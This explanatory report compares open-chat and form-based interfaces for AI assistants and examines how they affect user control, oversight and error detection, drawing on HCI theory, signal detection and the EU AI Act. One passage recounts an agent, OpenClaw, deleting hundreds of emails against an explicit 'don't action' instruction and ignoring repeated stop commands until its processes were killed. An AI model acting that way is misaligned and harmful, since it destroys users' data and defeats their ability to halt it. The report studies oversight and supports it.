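# Interface design for AI assistants: structured workflows, open chat, and how well users catch errors

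## Two ways to give an assistant a task

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. The assistant answers requests or carries out tasks, such as summarising a contract, drafting a letter or sorting a spreadsheet. Users work with the model through an interface, and its designer chooses where they state a task, which settings they can see and change, and how the finished work looks. Those choices affect how far users can control what the assistant does and how easily they can review its work and catch its mistakes, which often appear in fluent prose that looks fine.

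Most people meet assistants through open chat, where the user types any request in free text and the assistant replies in a running conversation. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (Frank and Lund, 2025) describes the linear conversation as the dominant design across the products it lists, from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to programming tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor. A linear conversation has one thread, and every message builds on the earlier ones. Some products let users edit an earlier message, but they typically lose whatever followed it.

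The alternative is a pre-configured workflow, in which a designer has fixed the steps of a task, its inputs and the form of its output in advance. The user starts the task and adjusts its parameters, which are named settings such as a date range or a spending limit. A parameter usually has a default, the value that applies if the user doesn't change it, so users give part of their instructions by leaving settings unchanged. The designer may work for the assistant's maker or for the user's employer. The designer may also be the user, who may no longer remember the details of the setup.

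Either interface can start an agent, an assistant that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to take a series of actions with little input between steps. *Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's page for its agent product, describes scheduled tasks that run unattended and large projects that the agent splits into parts that it works on at the same time. The user comes back to a finished presentation or spreadsheet. Because the user gives so little input along the way, the opening instruction or the set-up behind it has to specify most of what they want.

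### From a blank box to a form

Few products rely entirely on one approach. *Beyond the Conversational Paradigm* (Colazzo, 2026) describes language model interfaces as a continuum from pure conversation to graphical controls layered on top of a chat, with no single best point. Colazzo suggests that controls could suit specialised tasks, while plain text might suit beginners and exploratory work. However, her paper is a plan for doctoral research, and she has yet to run the comparisons that would test these suggestions.

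The smallest change to an empty chat box is to add a suggested prompt, a button that supplies a ready-made request. Anthropic's February 2026 product announcement, *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise*, has several at the bottom. The one labelled "Improve my writing style" supplies a prompt of about 120 words, which includes instructions to ask one or two key questions if the assistant needs more information, avoid one of its tools, and keep replies brief and friendly. Anyone who clicks the button gives all of those instructions, probably without having thought of most of them.

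Users can also save a prompt under a short name and run it again by typing a slash and the name. Such a command can take arguments, which are values the user types and the program inserts into the saved text. *Built-in slash commands*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the programming agent Claude Code, gives an example for reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code). The user supplies the request's number, its priority and the person to assign it to. The rest of the prompt stays the same, including an instruction to focus on security, performance and code style. In DirectGPT, a research prototype that Frank and Lund discuss, users store frequent commands on a toolbar, such as swapping a selected word for a synonym, and the text changes in place instead of reappearing further down the conversation.

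A form shows users each input a task takes, so they don't have to remember the order. Since February 2026, slash commands in Claude Cowork have opened structured forms, and Anthropic compares running a command like "generate report" to filling out a brief.

Companies can set much more than the fields in advance. Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude* describes plugins as packages that combine skills (saved instructions for a kind of work), connectors to outside services such as Google Drive, and sub-agents for parts of a job. When Anthropic introduced plugins in January 2026, it said that the user sets the goal and the plugin specifies how the work should go, which tools and data to use, and which commands a team sees. Employees can't edit a plugin that their organisation manages, and they can't turn it off if the organisation has marked it as required. Users have more freedom with their own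 plugins. The "Customize" button in Cowork opens a new task in which the user and Claude discuss and adjust the plugin.

A workflow can also have several steps, with checkpoints where the system stops until the user approves, edits or refuses. For example, a workflow for a monthly report might gather the figures, stop for approval, and then write the text.

All of these controls were built in advance, but a chat can also generate controls in response to a request. Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond ChatBots*, built an early prototype called ExploreLLM, in which a user types a request such as planning a trip to Tokyo and the language model breaks it into sub-tasks. These appear as cards for dates and duration, flights, travel documents, and places to stay. Each card opens to show at least five options with checkboxes. Users can also enter personal preferences at any time, such as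 "I like art and ramen", and these go into every later request to the model, along with the boxes they have ticked. At the end, a button produces a summary. The designers wrote the prompts that generate the cards and options, but nobody wrote a form for Tokyo. An interaction can therefore start as a completely open request and become structured moments later, so it doesn't always have a single place on the continuum between open chat and structured workflows.

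### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) predates today's AI assistants but provides a vocabulary for comparing them. It starts from the distance between what people have in mind and what a machine accepts and displays. Users cross the gulf of execution when they turn a goal into something the system can act on, and the gulf of evaluation when they work out from what the system displays whether they have reached that goal. A good interface narrows both gulfs, and users must bridge whatever remains with mental effort.

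Each gulf has two parts. Semantic distance lies between the user's intention and the meaning of the available expressions. It depends on whether users can express what they want at all, and whether they can do so concisely. Articulatory distance lies between an expression's meaning and its physical form, such as a typed word, a drag of the mouse or a moving needle. Semantic distance matters most for assistants. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate it on the evaluation side with an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. The gauge shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it, remember earlier readings and work out the rate. The gauge provides all the information needed, but as levels rather than as a rate. A second gauge that shows the rate directly removes the need for this calculation.

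They also contrast two metaphors for an interface. In a conversation, the user and the system exchange statements about a world the user doesn't see, and the interface acts as an intermediary. In a model world, the objects themselves are on the screen (or appear to be), and the user acts on them and watches them change. For example, a traditional file list contains the files' names, and acting on a name on the screen does nothing to the file. On a modern desktop, the user drags an icon and the file moves. The article observes that people in a conversation can refer to what somebody said earlier but can't operate on it.

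Chat and forms both fit the conversation model rather than the model world. Someone who fills in fields for period and currency is still describing a task to an intermediary, only in a much narrower language. A model world of expense claims would present the claims themselves in a table, where the user could sort by amount, open a receipt and mark a claim as refused. Both workflows and chats may deliver their results in such a table, so how the user states the task and how the user works with the result are separate design decisions.

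A form resembles the specialised language that Hutchins and colleagues discuss. A language that matches one kind of task makes that task easy to specify, but the designer gives up generality. In the extreme case, users can easily do everything within the domain but nothing outside it. Hutchins and colleagues also describe a less obvious drawback. Users who adapt to a system come to think about the work in its terms, so some intentions may never occur to them. For example, a person who has filled in the same four fields every month for two years might stop wondering about anything the form doesn't cover.

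How direct an interface is depends on the task, which the article illustrates with musical instruments. A piano is more direct than a violin for sounding middle C, because one key plays the note and the player can't play it out of tune. For vibrato and fine shades of expression, the violin gives more direct access to the sound. The article also acknowledges that model worlds have limits. It grants that a script handles repetitive operations best and that giving up conversation means giving up descriptions, which are very powerful in some contexts. Desain (1988), in *Direct manipulation and the design of user interfaces*, similarly compared natural language with direct manipulation and found them complementary in many respects.

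In 1985, talking to a computer mostly meant using a command language, and users had to translate their intentions into it. Users can now give an assistant roughly the sentence they would say to a colleague. This narrows the gulf of execution a lot, at least in the sense that they can express almost anything. It narrows the gulf of evaluation less, since the user still has to compare the answer with the goal.

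### Doing the work or handing it over

In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star (an early computer with windows and icons), Johnson and Roberts observe that the choice of interface also changes how people regard the machine. Manipulating objects encourages users to think of the system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or a coworker.

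*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents edited excerpts from a public debate about which of the two users should want. Ben Shneiderman, who had coined the term "direct manipulation", argued that users take responsibility for results only when they can see what is going on, predict what an action will do and reverse it. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate the patterns that people notice by eye. On a display of 4,700 juvenile court cases, his team saw some odd lines, suspected a bug, and found that the lines were young people brought in on the same day in drug raids. He also cited a leading AI researcher's report that users tended to tell the makers of planning software "what we really want to do is change these parameters", which the interface didn't allow. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who built software agents, replied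 that people have to keep track of more and more things, and that past some point they must delegate, however good the controls are. She said that she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it. By the end, their positions were closer than the title suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms below the surface, so long as the part that users deal with stays predictable. Maes pointed out that some of the disagreement arose because he studied professionals with well-ordered data, while she studied untrained people on a chaotic web, in applications where a wrong suggestion does almost no harm.

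One of her own agents already combined the two ideas. In Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at MIT, a user who wanted to sell a second-hand CD set four parameters for an agent: a starting price of $12, a minimum of $9, a deadline of two months, and an instruction to hold the price until near the end. The agent then handled the whole negotiation.

Much of the office work that people now give to assistants falls between Shneiderman's cases and Maes's. Expense claims, for instance, contain orderly data, but hardly anyone wants to check them by hand, and a mistake costs somebody money.

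### Two hundred expense claims

In this invented example, a finance officer has a spreadsheet of 200 expense claims from the second quarter, one per row, and a folder of scanned receipts. Most of the amounts are in euros, some in dollars or Swiss francs. The company's travel policy has two versions, 3 and 4, and version 4 has applied since January. The policy lets each department set its daily spending limit, and hers is €120. She wants to know which claims she can pay. The same language model checks the claims whether she uses the chat or the form.

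In the chat she attaches the spreadsheet, the receipts and the policy, and types, "Please check these expense claims against our travel policy and tell me which ones break it." A few minutes later the assistant replies that 23 of the 200 claims seem to break the policy and six are unclear. It lists the 23 under headings such as missing receipts and amounts over the limit, explains each in a line, and offers to draft messages to the travellers. She might then ask why claim 88 is on the list, or add that the sales team had permission to exceed the limit during a trade fair in May, and each new answer appears below the last. Her message didn't specify a period, currency, limit or policy version, so the assistant took these from the files or inferred them, and its reply may not mention them.

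The form belongs to a workflow called "Check expense claims", which a colleague in another department set up. The form has four fields, each with a default.

| Field | Default | What she enters |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Last full month | 1 April to 30 June |
| Currency | Euro | (leaves the default) |
| Spending limit per day | €100 | €120 |
| Policy version | Latest (version 4) | (leaves the default) |

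She attaches the same spreadsheet and receipts; the workflow already contains the policy. When she presses the start button, a progress line shows the workflow converting the amounts, matching the receipts and comparing each claim with the rules. She then receives a table of 200 rows, each with the claim number, the traveller, the amount in euros, a verdict (pass, breach or unclear) and the number of the rule behind the verdict. Her four settings appear at the top. There are 171 passes, 23 breaches and six unclear cases. These totals match those in the chat, but the claims in each group may differ. She can sort the table, or change the limit and run the whole check again. The workflow has no field for the trade fair, so she either checks the sales team's claims by hand or asks her colleague to add one.

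## What control, oversight and error detection mean

Some of the 200 verdicts in the finance officer's table may be wrong. Whether she catches and corrects them depends on how much control she has over the check, how closely she reviews it, and whether she can tell a wrong verdict from a right one. An interface can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

Control is the user's power to determine what the assistant does and produces. Oversight is watching or reviewing the assistant's work closely enough to notice, understand and correct problems. Error detection is the narrower task of telling wrong output from right output. Researchers measure it by counting both the errors a person catches and the false alarms they raise.

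### Control of the request, the process and the result

Users control the request when they decide what the assistant should do and on what terms. The finance officer had more of this control in the chat than in the form, because only the chat let her mention the trade fair. Users control the process when they decide how the work proceeds, for example by choosing which tools the assistant may use or by stopping it partway. She had little of this control in either interface, and the form's progress line let her watch the steps but not change them. Users control the result when they can accept, edit, refuse or undo what the assistant produces. She could overrule any verdict before she paid the claims, but after that she would have to ask for the money back.

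Typing an instruction or ticking a box gives a user control only if it changes what happens. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a broken stop button. Halting a whole production line is unattractive because it is expensive, but it is a real option because it works. Cancelling the expense check at row 190 would also be a real option, though an annoying one.

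### Noticing, diagnosing and intervening

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce a risk. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The overseer can be the system's user or someone else, such as a senior radiologist who audits other people's diagnoses. With AI office assistants, the overseer is usually the user.

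Claim 141, for example, is a dinner for 118 Swiss francs. The assistant read the amount as euros and passed it, but at that day's exchange rate it exceeds the €120 limit. To notice the mistake, the officer needs a cue. The table shows €118, which looks fine, so she would have to open the receipt. To diagnose the mistake, she has to work out that the assistant ignored the currency and has probably misread other Swiss receipts too. If she thinks it is an isolated slip, she will correct claim 141 and pay the other claims as they stand. To intervene, she needs the authority to change a verdict, and she has to act before the payment run goes out.

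Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Successful monitoring requires that relevant information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Successful intervention requires that the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that the action is feasible at that moment. They also describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they identify inadequate output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone. A handover depends on some sign that the system needs help. The expense workflow gives this sign for the six claims it marks as unclear, but it passed claim 141 without one.

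Effective oversight takes more than information and the authority to act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* sets four conditions: causal power (the overseer can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation and what would help), self-control (they can pay attention and carry out a decision) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). An officer with every receipt in front of her would fall short if she were too tired to concentrate by row 150, or if her bonus depended on closing the quarter by Friday. The paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much of each condition an overseer needs depends on the task.

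### Having one without the others

Suppose the finance officer sets all four fields carefully, then pays the 171 claims that passed without opening the table. She has controlled the request as far as the form allows, but she hasn't overseen anything or detected any errors. A traveller in the sales team is notified that he broke the policy and immediately sees that the check didn't account for the trade fair, but he can only write to finance and wait. He has detected an error, but he has no control over the check and was never responsible for reviewing it. The officer's deputy might read all 200 rows with full authority to stop the payments and still miss claim 141 because its row contains no reference to francs.

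In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, immediately saw that an AI agent was making a mistake but could do very little about it. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her posts about what followed. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and carried on even though she repeatedly told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed its processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Her typed commands were pseudo-options, since they didn't stop the agent.

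Yue had felt in control before the deletions began. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files. She later said she had become overconfident. She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses earlier parts of a long session to free up space, and that her instruction got lost in the process. The agent instead wrote that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but this is weak evidence because she had just restated the rule in her question. On either account, her rule was text that the model could lose or disregard, and no separate mechanism required her approval before deletions.

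Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so. Researchers can ask users how much agency they felt, as in a negotiation experiment described later, but the answers measure only that feeling, which can differ from the control users actually had. Yue, for example, would presumably have given high ratings the day before.

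### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's skill from her readiness to object. In the expense example, the signal is a wrong verdict, which means the assistant either passed a claim that breaks the policy or marked a good claim as a breach. When the verdict is wrong, the officer's response is a hit if she queries it and a miss if she accepts it. When the verdict is right, querying it is a false alarm and accepting it is a correct rejection.

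In this example, 10 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, and she queries 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The table compares this case with one where a better assistant gets only two verdicts wrong and her skill stays the same. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

| | 10 wrong verdicts | 2 wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 6 | 1.2 |
| Misses | 4 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 9.5 | 9.9 |
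| Correct rejections | 180.5 | 188.1 |
| Share of queries that find an error | 39% | 11% |

She reviews equally well in both columns, but with the better assistant about nine in ten of her queries find no error. Anyone who saw that result every quarter would be tempted to stop raising queries.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the basic version of the theory to model people who work with an automated classifier. Applied to the officer, it assumes that each verdict gives her a certain strength of evidence that something is wrong. For right verdicts, these strengths form a bell curve. For wrong verdicts, they form a second curve of the same width, shifted towards stronger evidence. Her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At zero the curves coincide, and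 she can't tell wrong from right. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For her, that gives 0.253 − (−1.645), or about 1.9.

The criterion is the strength of evidence at which she decides to query a verdict. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. To catch eight of the ten wrong verdicts with the same d′, she would have to query about 28 right ones instead of 9.5. An interface that makes her more suspicious of everything lowers her criterion. To raise d′, an interface has to help her tell wrong verdicts from right ones, perhaps by placing each receipt next to the amount the assistant read from it.

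Where she should set the criterion depends on how common errors are and what each outcome costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. It expresses the criterion as a ratio, β: how many times likelier the evidence must be with a wrong verdict than with a right one before she queries it. If costs are counted relative to a correct decision, the best value is

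β = (right verdicts ÷ wrong verdicts) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The officer catches 60% of the wrong verdicts and queries 5% of the right ones, which corresponds to a β of about 3.7. With ten wrong verdicts, this is the best setting if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm. If there are only two wrong verdicts and the same weighting applies, the best β rises to about 20. At that setting she would catch 27% of the wrong verdicts and query 0.6% of the right ones. She would make fewer than two queries on average in the whole table, and would more likely than not miss both errors.

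A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, since she may have adjusted sensibly to a good assistant. Whether the adjustment is sensible depends on the consequences of an error. A five-to-one ratio might be reasonable for a dinner that is €6 over the limit, but not for a forged receipt.

A single d′ for the whole table also hides differences between types of error. A missing receipt is easy to spot, but the francs in claim 141 are a silent error, a mistake in plausible output that no failed test, warning or visible fault reveals. Her d′ for silent errors could be close to zero even if her overall d′ is reasonably good.

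### Appropriate reliance and its substitutes

Appropriate reliance usually means following an assistant when it is right and not when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations in AI-assisted decisions, notes that definitions vary. The labels can be confusing too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares several sets of labels, and when someone starts with a wrong answer and then accepts correct advice, this is labelled "correct AI reliance" in one set and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

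*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures for cases in which the person and the system initially disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the system's answer when the system is right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they are right. For example, the officer might judge some claims herself before she sees the assistant's verdicts, and disagree with it on 12. If the assistant is right about eight of these and she switches on six, her relative AI reliance is 75%. If she is right about the other four and keeps her answer on three, her relative self-reliance is also 75%. She has switched seven times in total. A colleague who switches on three of the eight and all four of the others has also switched seven times, but his scores are 38% and 0%.

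Both measures require a first answer, which most users of an assistant don't have. The officer delegated the check so that she wouldn't have to judge 200 claims herself. Hits and false alarms suit the review of finished work better, because they don't require her to form her own verdict first.

Agreement rates are easier to collect, but they are a poor measure of detection. In the example with ten wrong verdicts, the officer accepts 92% of the assistant's verdicts. Someone who queried the same number of claims at random would also accept 92%, but would catch fewer than one error on average. Accuracy can mislead as well. If each of the officer's first reactions is scored as right or wrong, she gets 93%, while a colleague who accepts everything unread gets 95%. She does better only after she has followed up her queries. If she resolves them all correctly, 98% of the final verdicts are right.

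*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of studies that compare AI aids by accuracy and agreement alone. Two designs can produce the same overall performance even though one changes how much evidence people require before deciding, and therefore the kinds of errors they make. The paper's findings suggest that expertise in the subject doesn't protect people from this shift.

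Trust scores measure an attitude, and people don't always act on their attitudes. A user may accept work from an assistant they distrust because a deadline is close, or check every total out of habit despite trusting it. Confidence ratings are a poor guide to missed errors, because people who haven't noticed an error have no particular reason to feel less sure. Experiments described later find that their confidence stays high.

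### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Developers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider, which puts the system on the market, can build in these measures or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

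The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to control the result by disregarding, overriding or reversing the output, and to control the process by safely halting the system with a stop button or similar procedure. The list doesn't include control of the request. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

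Article 14 also names automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. This is a modest demand, since a reviewer can know about automation bias and still accept an incorrect claim. The article doesn't set a rate at which overseers must catch errors.

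Such a rate would be hard to apply in some cases. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, discusses a hiring system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which signals unfairness under the provider's standard in this example. The overseer or a supervisor might still judge the shortlist fair, and inviting one more woman would have closed the gap. If people can't agree whether the output is wrong, they can't classify accepting it as a miss or a correct rejection, and it is difficult to show that automation bias influenced the decision.

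Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national governance and conformity assessment. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product legislation listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

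Many office assistants will probably fall outside these rules. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, employee monitoring, performance evaluation and decisions on promotion or dismissal among the Annex III uses. A workflow that only compares receipts with a travel policy doesn't obviously belong among these uses, but it might if the company used the number of breaches to evaluate staff.

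## Errors made in stating the task

An assistant can carry out an instruction correctly and still give the wrong result, because the instruction was wrong. Suppose the finance officer asks the assistant to check her 200 claims against version 3 of the travel policy, which version 4 replaced in January. Every verdict might be correct under version 3. She could open all 200 receipts, find that the amounts match, and still pay claims that the current policy forbids.

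The wrong version could get into the check in at least eight ways, four in the chat and four in the form. Some of these ways involve details that differ from the original example, where the form defaulted to the latest version.

| Error | How it happens | Can she see it before the work starts? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: omission | She doesn't mention a version, and the folder contains both | No, her message looks complete |
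| Chat: ambiguity | She writes "the new policy", and version 3 has the file name "Travel policy NEW" | Only if she thinks of the other file |
| Chat: unseen assumption | The assistant picks version 3 because some travellers cite it | No, unless the assistant asks or states its choice first |
| Chat: drift | She asks how version 3 would treat one claim, returns to version 4, and later verdicts still use version 3 | No, her instructions are correct |
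| Form: wrong value in a valid field | She picks version 3 from the menu | Yes, if she rereads the field |
| Form: unnoticed default | Her colleague set the default to version 3 last year | Yes, if the form displays the field and she looks at it |
| Form: wrong mode | The form has an "audit" setting that applies old rules, and somebody left it on | Only if the form shows the setting clearly |
| Form: task doesn't fit | Some late claims are for December trips, when version 3 applied, but the form takes one version for the whole batch | Yes, if she knows about those trips |

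Users usually make mistakes in the chat by leaving something out, while a mistake in the form is more often a visible wrong entry in a field that looks exactly like the correct ones.

### What users leave unsaid

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) explains why people leave so much out of their prompts. It adds the gulf of envisioning to the gulfs of execution and evaluation, and observes that interface research had mostly taken the user's intention as given. Someone who clicks "Bold" has already decided what to make bold, but people using a language model often have to work out what they want while they write the request. "Write a toast for Taylor" is clear, but it leaves out that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and that the toast should be funny and last five minutes.

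The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a first intention like this and a prompt that would produce a good result. Subramonyam and colleagues divide it into a capability gap (what can the model do?), an instruction gap (how should I tell it?) and an intentionality gap (what should I expect back?). The finance officer might not know whether the assistant can read scanned receipts, whether she needs to mention policy versions, or whether she wants a list of breaches or a verdict on every claim. The argument is based on cognitive science and an analysis of existing interfaces, so we can't tell from it how often people encounter each gap.

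In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed ten participants using a tool called BotDesigner to build a tutorial chatbot on GPT-3 with written instructions alone. According to AI2050's *Community Perspective* interview with co-author Qian Yang, four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience. The participants tried out prompts opportunistically and struggled to make systematic progress. They also instructed the model as they would a person. They were polite, and they disliked repeating an instruction even after the researchers told them that repetition helped.

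That last piece of advice dates from the GPT-3 era, and current models depend much less on how a prompt is worded. But people tend to judge a prompt by whether it worked once, and better models won't necessarily change that. The content of a request may matter more than its phrasing. In a randomised experiment with 30 novices, Ma and co-workers (2025) found that training in how to state requirements improved performance by 20%, compared with 1% for ordinary training in prompting.

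*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a core design challenge. It calls for easier ways to guide models and for models that understand users better.

### Gaps that the assistant fills

The effect of an omission depends on what kind of information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or absent. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than for the fully specified version, partly because some agents stopped to ask for what they needed. Unclear context mostly made the work more expensive without improving success. An unclear constraint reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance with the constraint by 73 points. When the constraint was absent, every completed run failed the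 compliance checks.

When a user leaves out a limit, an exception or a policy version, the agent unsurprisingly breaks the rule it wasn't given. It is more worrying that the agent can still finish the work, because the user may then not notice the omission. If she forgets to say what she wants, she will probably find out, because the agent stops or produces something useless.

The assistant could prevent this by asking, or at least by saying what it assumed. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies how agents deal with missing information. Some ask and wait, some ask while continuing, some flag their assumptions, and some treat an unsupported assumption as established. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses a similar classification for research agents. If the assistant flags an assumption ("I used version 3 of the policy"), the officer can correct it, although she may only see it once the work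 is done.

Even the newest agents rarely ask clarifying questions on some tasks. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits, omitted requirements were concentrated in tasks that involved finding information. On these tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated.

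### Medical scenarios with 1,298 members of the public

The largest test of what ordinary people leave out when they state a task is a medical study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios from a set of ten, each describing a person's symptoms and some background. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

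The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Some of that loss occurred in the request. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers sampled, the first message contained only part of the relevant information. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, reported severe stomach pains after a takeaway meal but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar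 terms, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

However, omission can't explain the whole gap. About two-thirds of the GPT-4o conversations mentioned at least one relevant condition, so many participants received a correct suggestion and didn't use it. They failed to evaluate the output, and giving the model a fuller description wouldn't necessarily have fixed that.

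The participants were given the relevant facts in writing, whereas real patients have to decide which of their sensations and circumstances are relevant. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health conversations with chatbots, found people who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and impossible to act on. A single detail can change the right advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes a symptom query that would call for emergency care if the user then reported weakness on one side, but possibly only self-care if they had skipped a meal and recovered quickly.

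All three models in the experiment date from the first half of 2024, so the 34.5% is not a reliable estimate for today's assistants. A newer model might reply with a question about where the pain was. Scores from models tested alone are also a poor guide to how far users have closed the gap with the models, because the models in the original experiment already scored 94.9% on identifying conditions.

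### Requests that change during a conversation

Users can fill in omitted details later in an open chat, but language models often perform worse when they receive the same information in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. The models tended to guess at missing details, produce a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer when later messages contradicted it. The gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same task also more than doubled.

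The problem has persisted in newer models. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and a GPT-5.6 model, on 414 tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7% when one message stated the whole task and 55.4% when the user spread it over several. Adding two messages that only clarified a requirement lowered accuracy further, to 51.0%.

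The researchers then had the user propose a change and reject it. In one example, a user who is buying four bags suggests buying two, then decides to keep four. The correct total is still $300, but a model may answer $150, the price of two. Average accuracy with such rejected proposals was 47.4%. Many of the new errors contained the rejected content, as though the user had accepted it. A passing question about version 3 could therefore affect the verdicts the finance officer had asked for under version 4, and she wouldn't discover this by rereading her own messages.

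The size of the loss depends a lot on the test. On the database tasks, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% when the request came in pieces, despite large differences in strength. The similar scores may partly reflect how the researchers divided or marked the tasks. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, used conversations with six changes, in which users revealed details, revised them or switched tasks. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, slightly worse than the older GPT 5.1. On software repair it fell only from 86% to 80%, while GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, mainly because it used up its allowance of tool calls. Newer models have improved at handling some kinds of changing request and hardly at all at others. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that larger models alone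 won't close the gap, because the problem is how models interpret what users say rather than their underlying ability.

These experiments used scripted or simulated users, who don't notice and object to wrong answers as a person might. But Laban and colleagues point out that their simulated users always supplied every necessary detail eventually, which real users often don't. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used follow-up questions from real patients, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this drop doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation.

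A user who suspects drift can start a new chat and restate everything in one message. When Laban and colleagues joined the fragments into a single bulleted list, the models recovered about 95% of their original performance. A completed form similarly lists the current settings with no history of abandoned ones.

### Questions before the work starts

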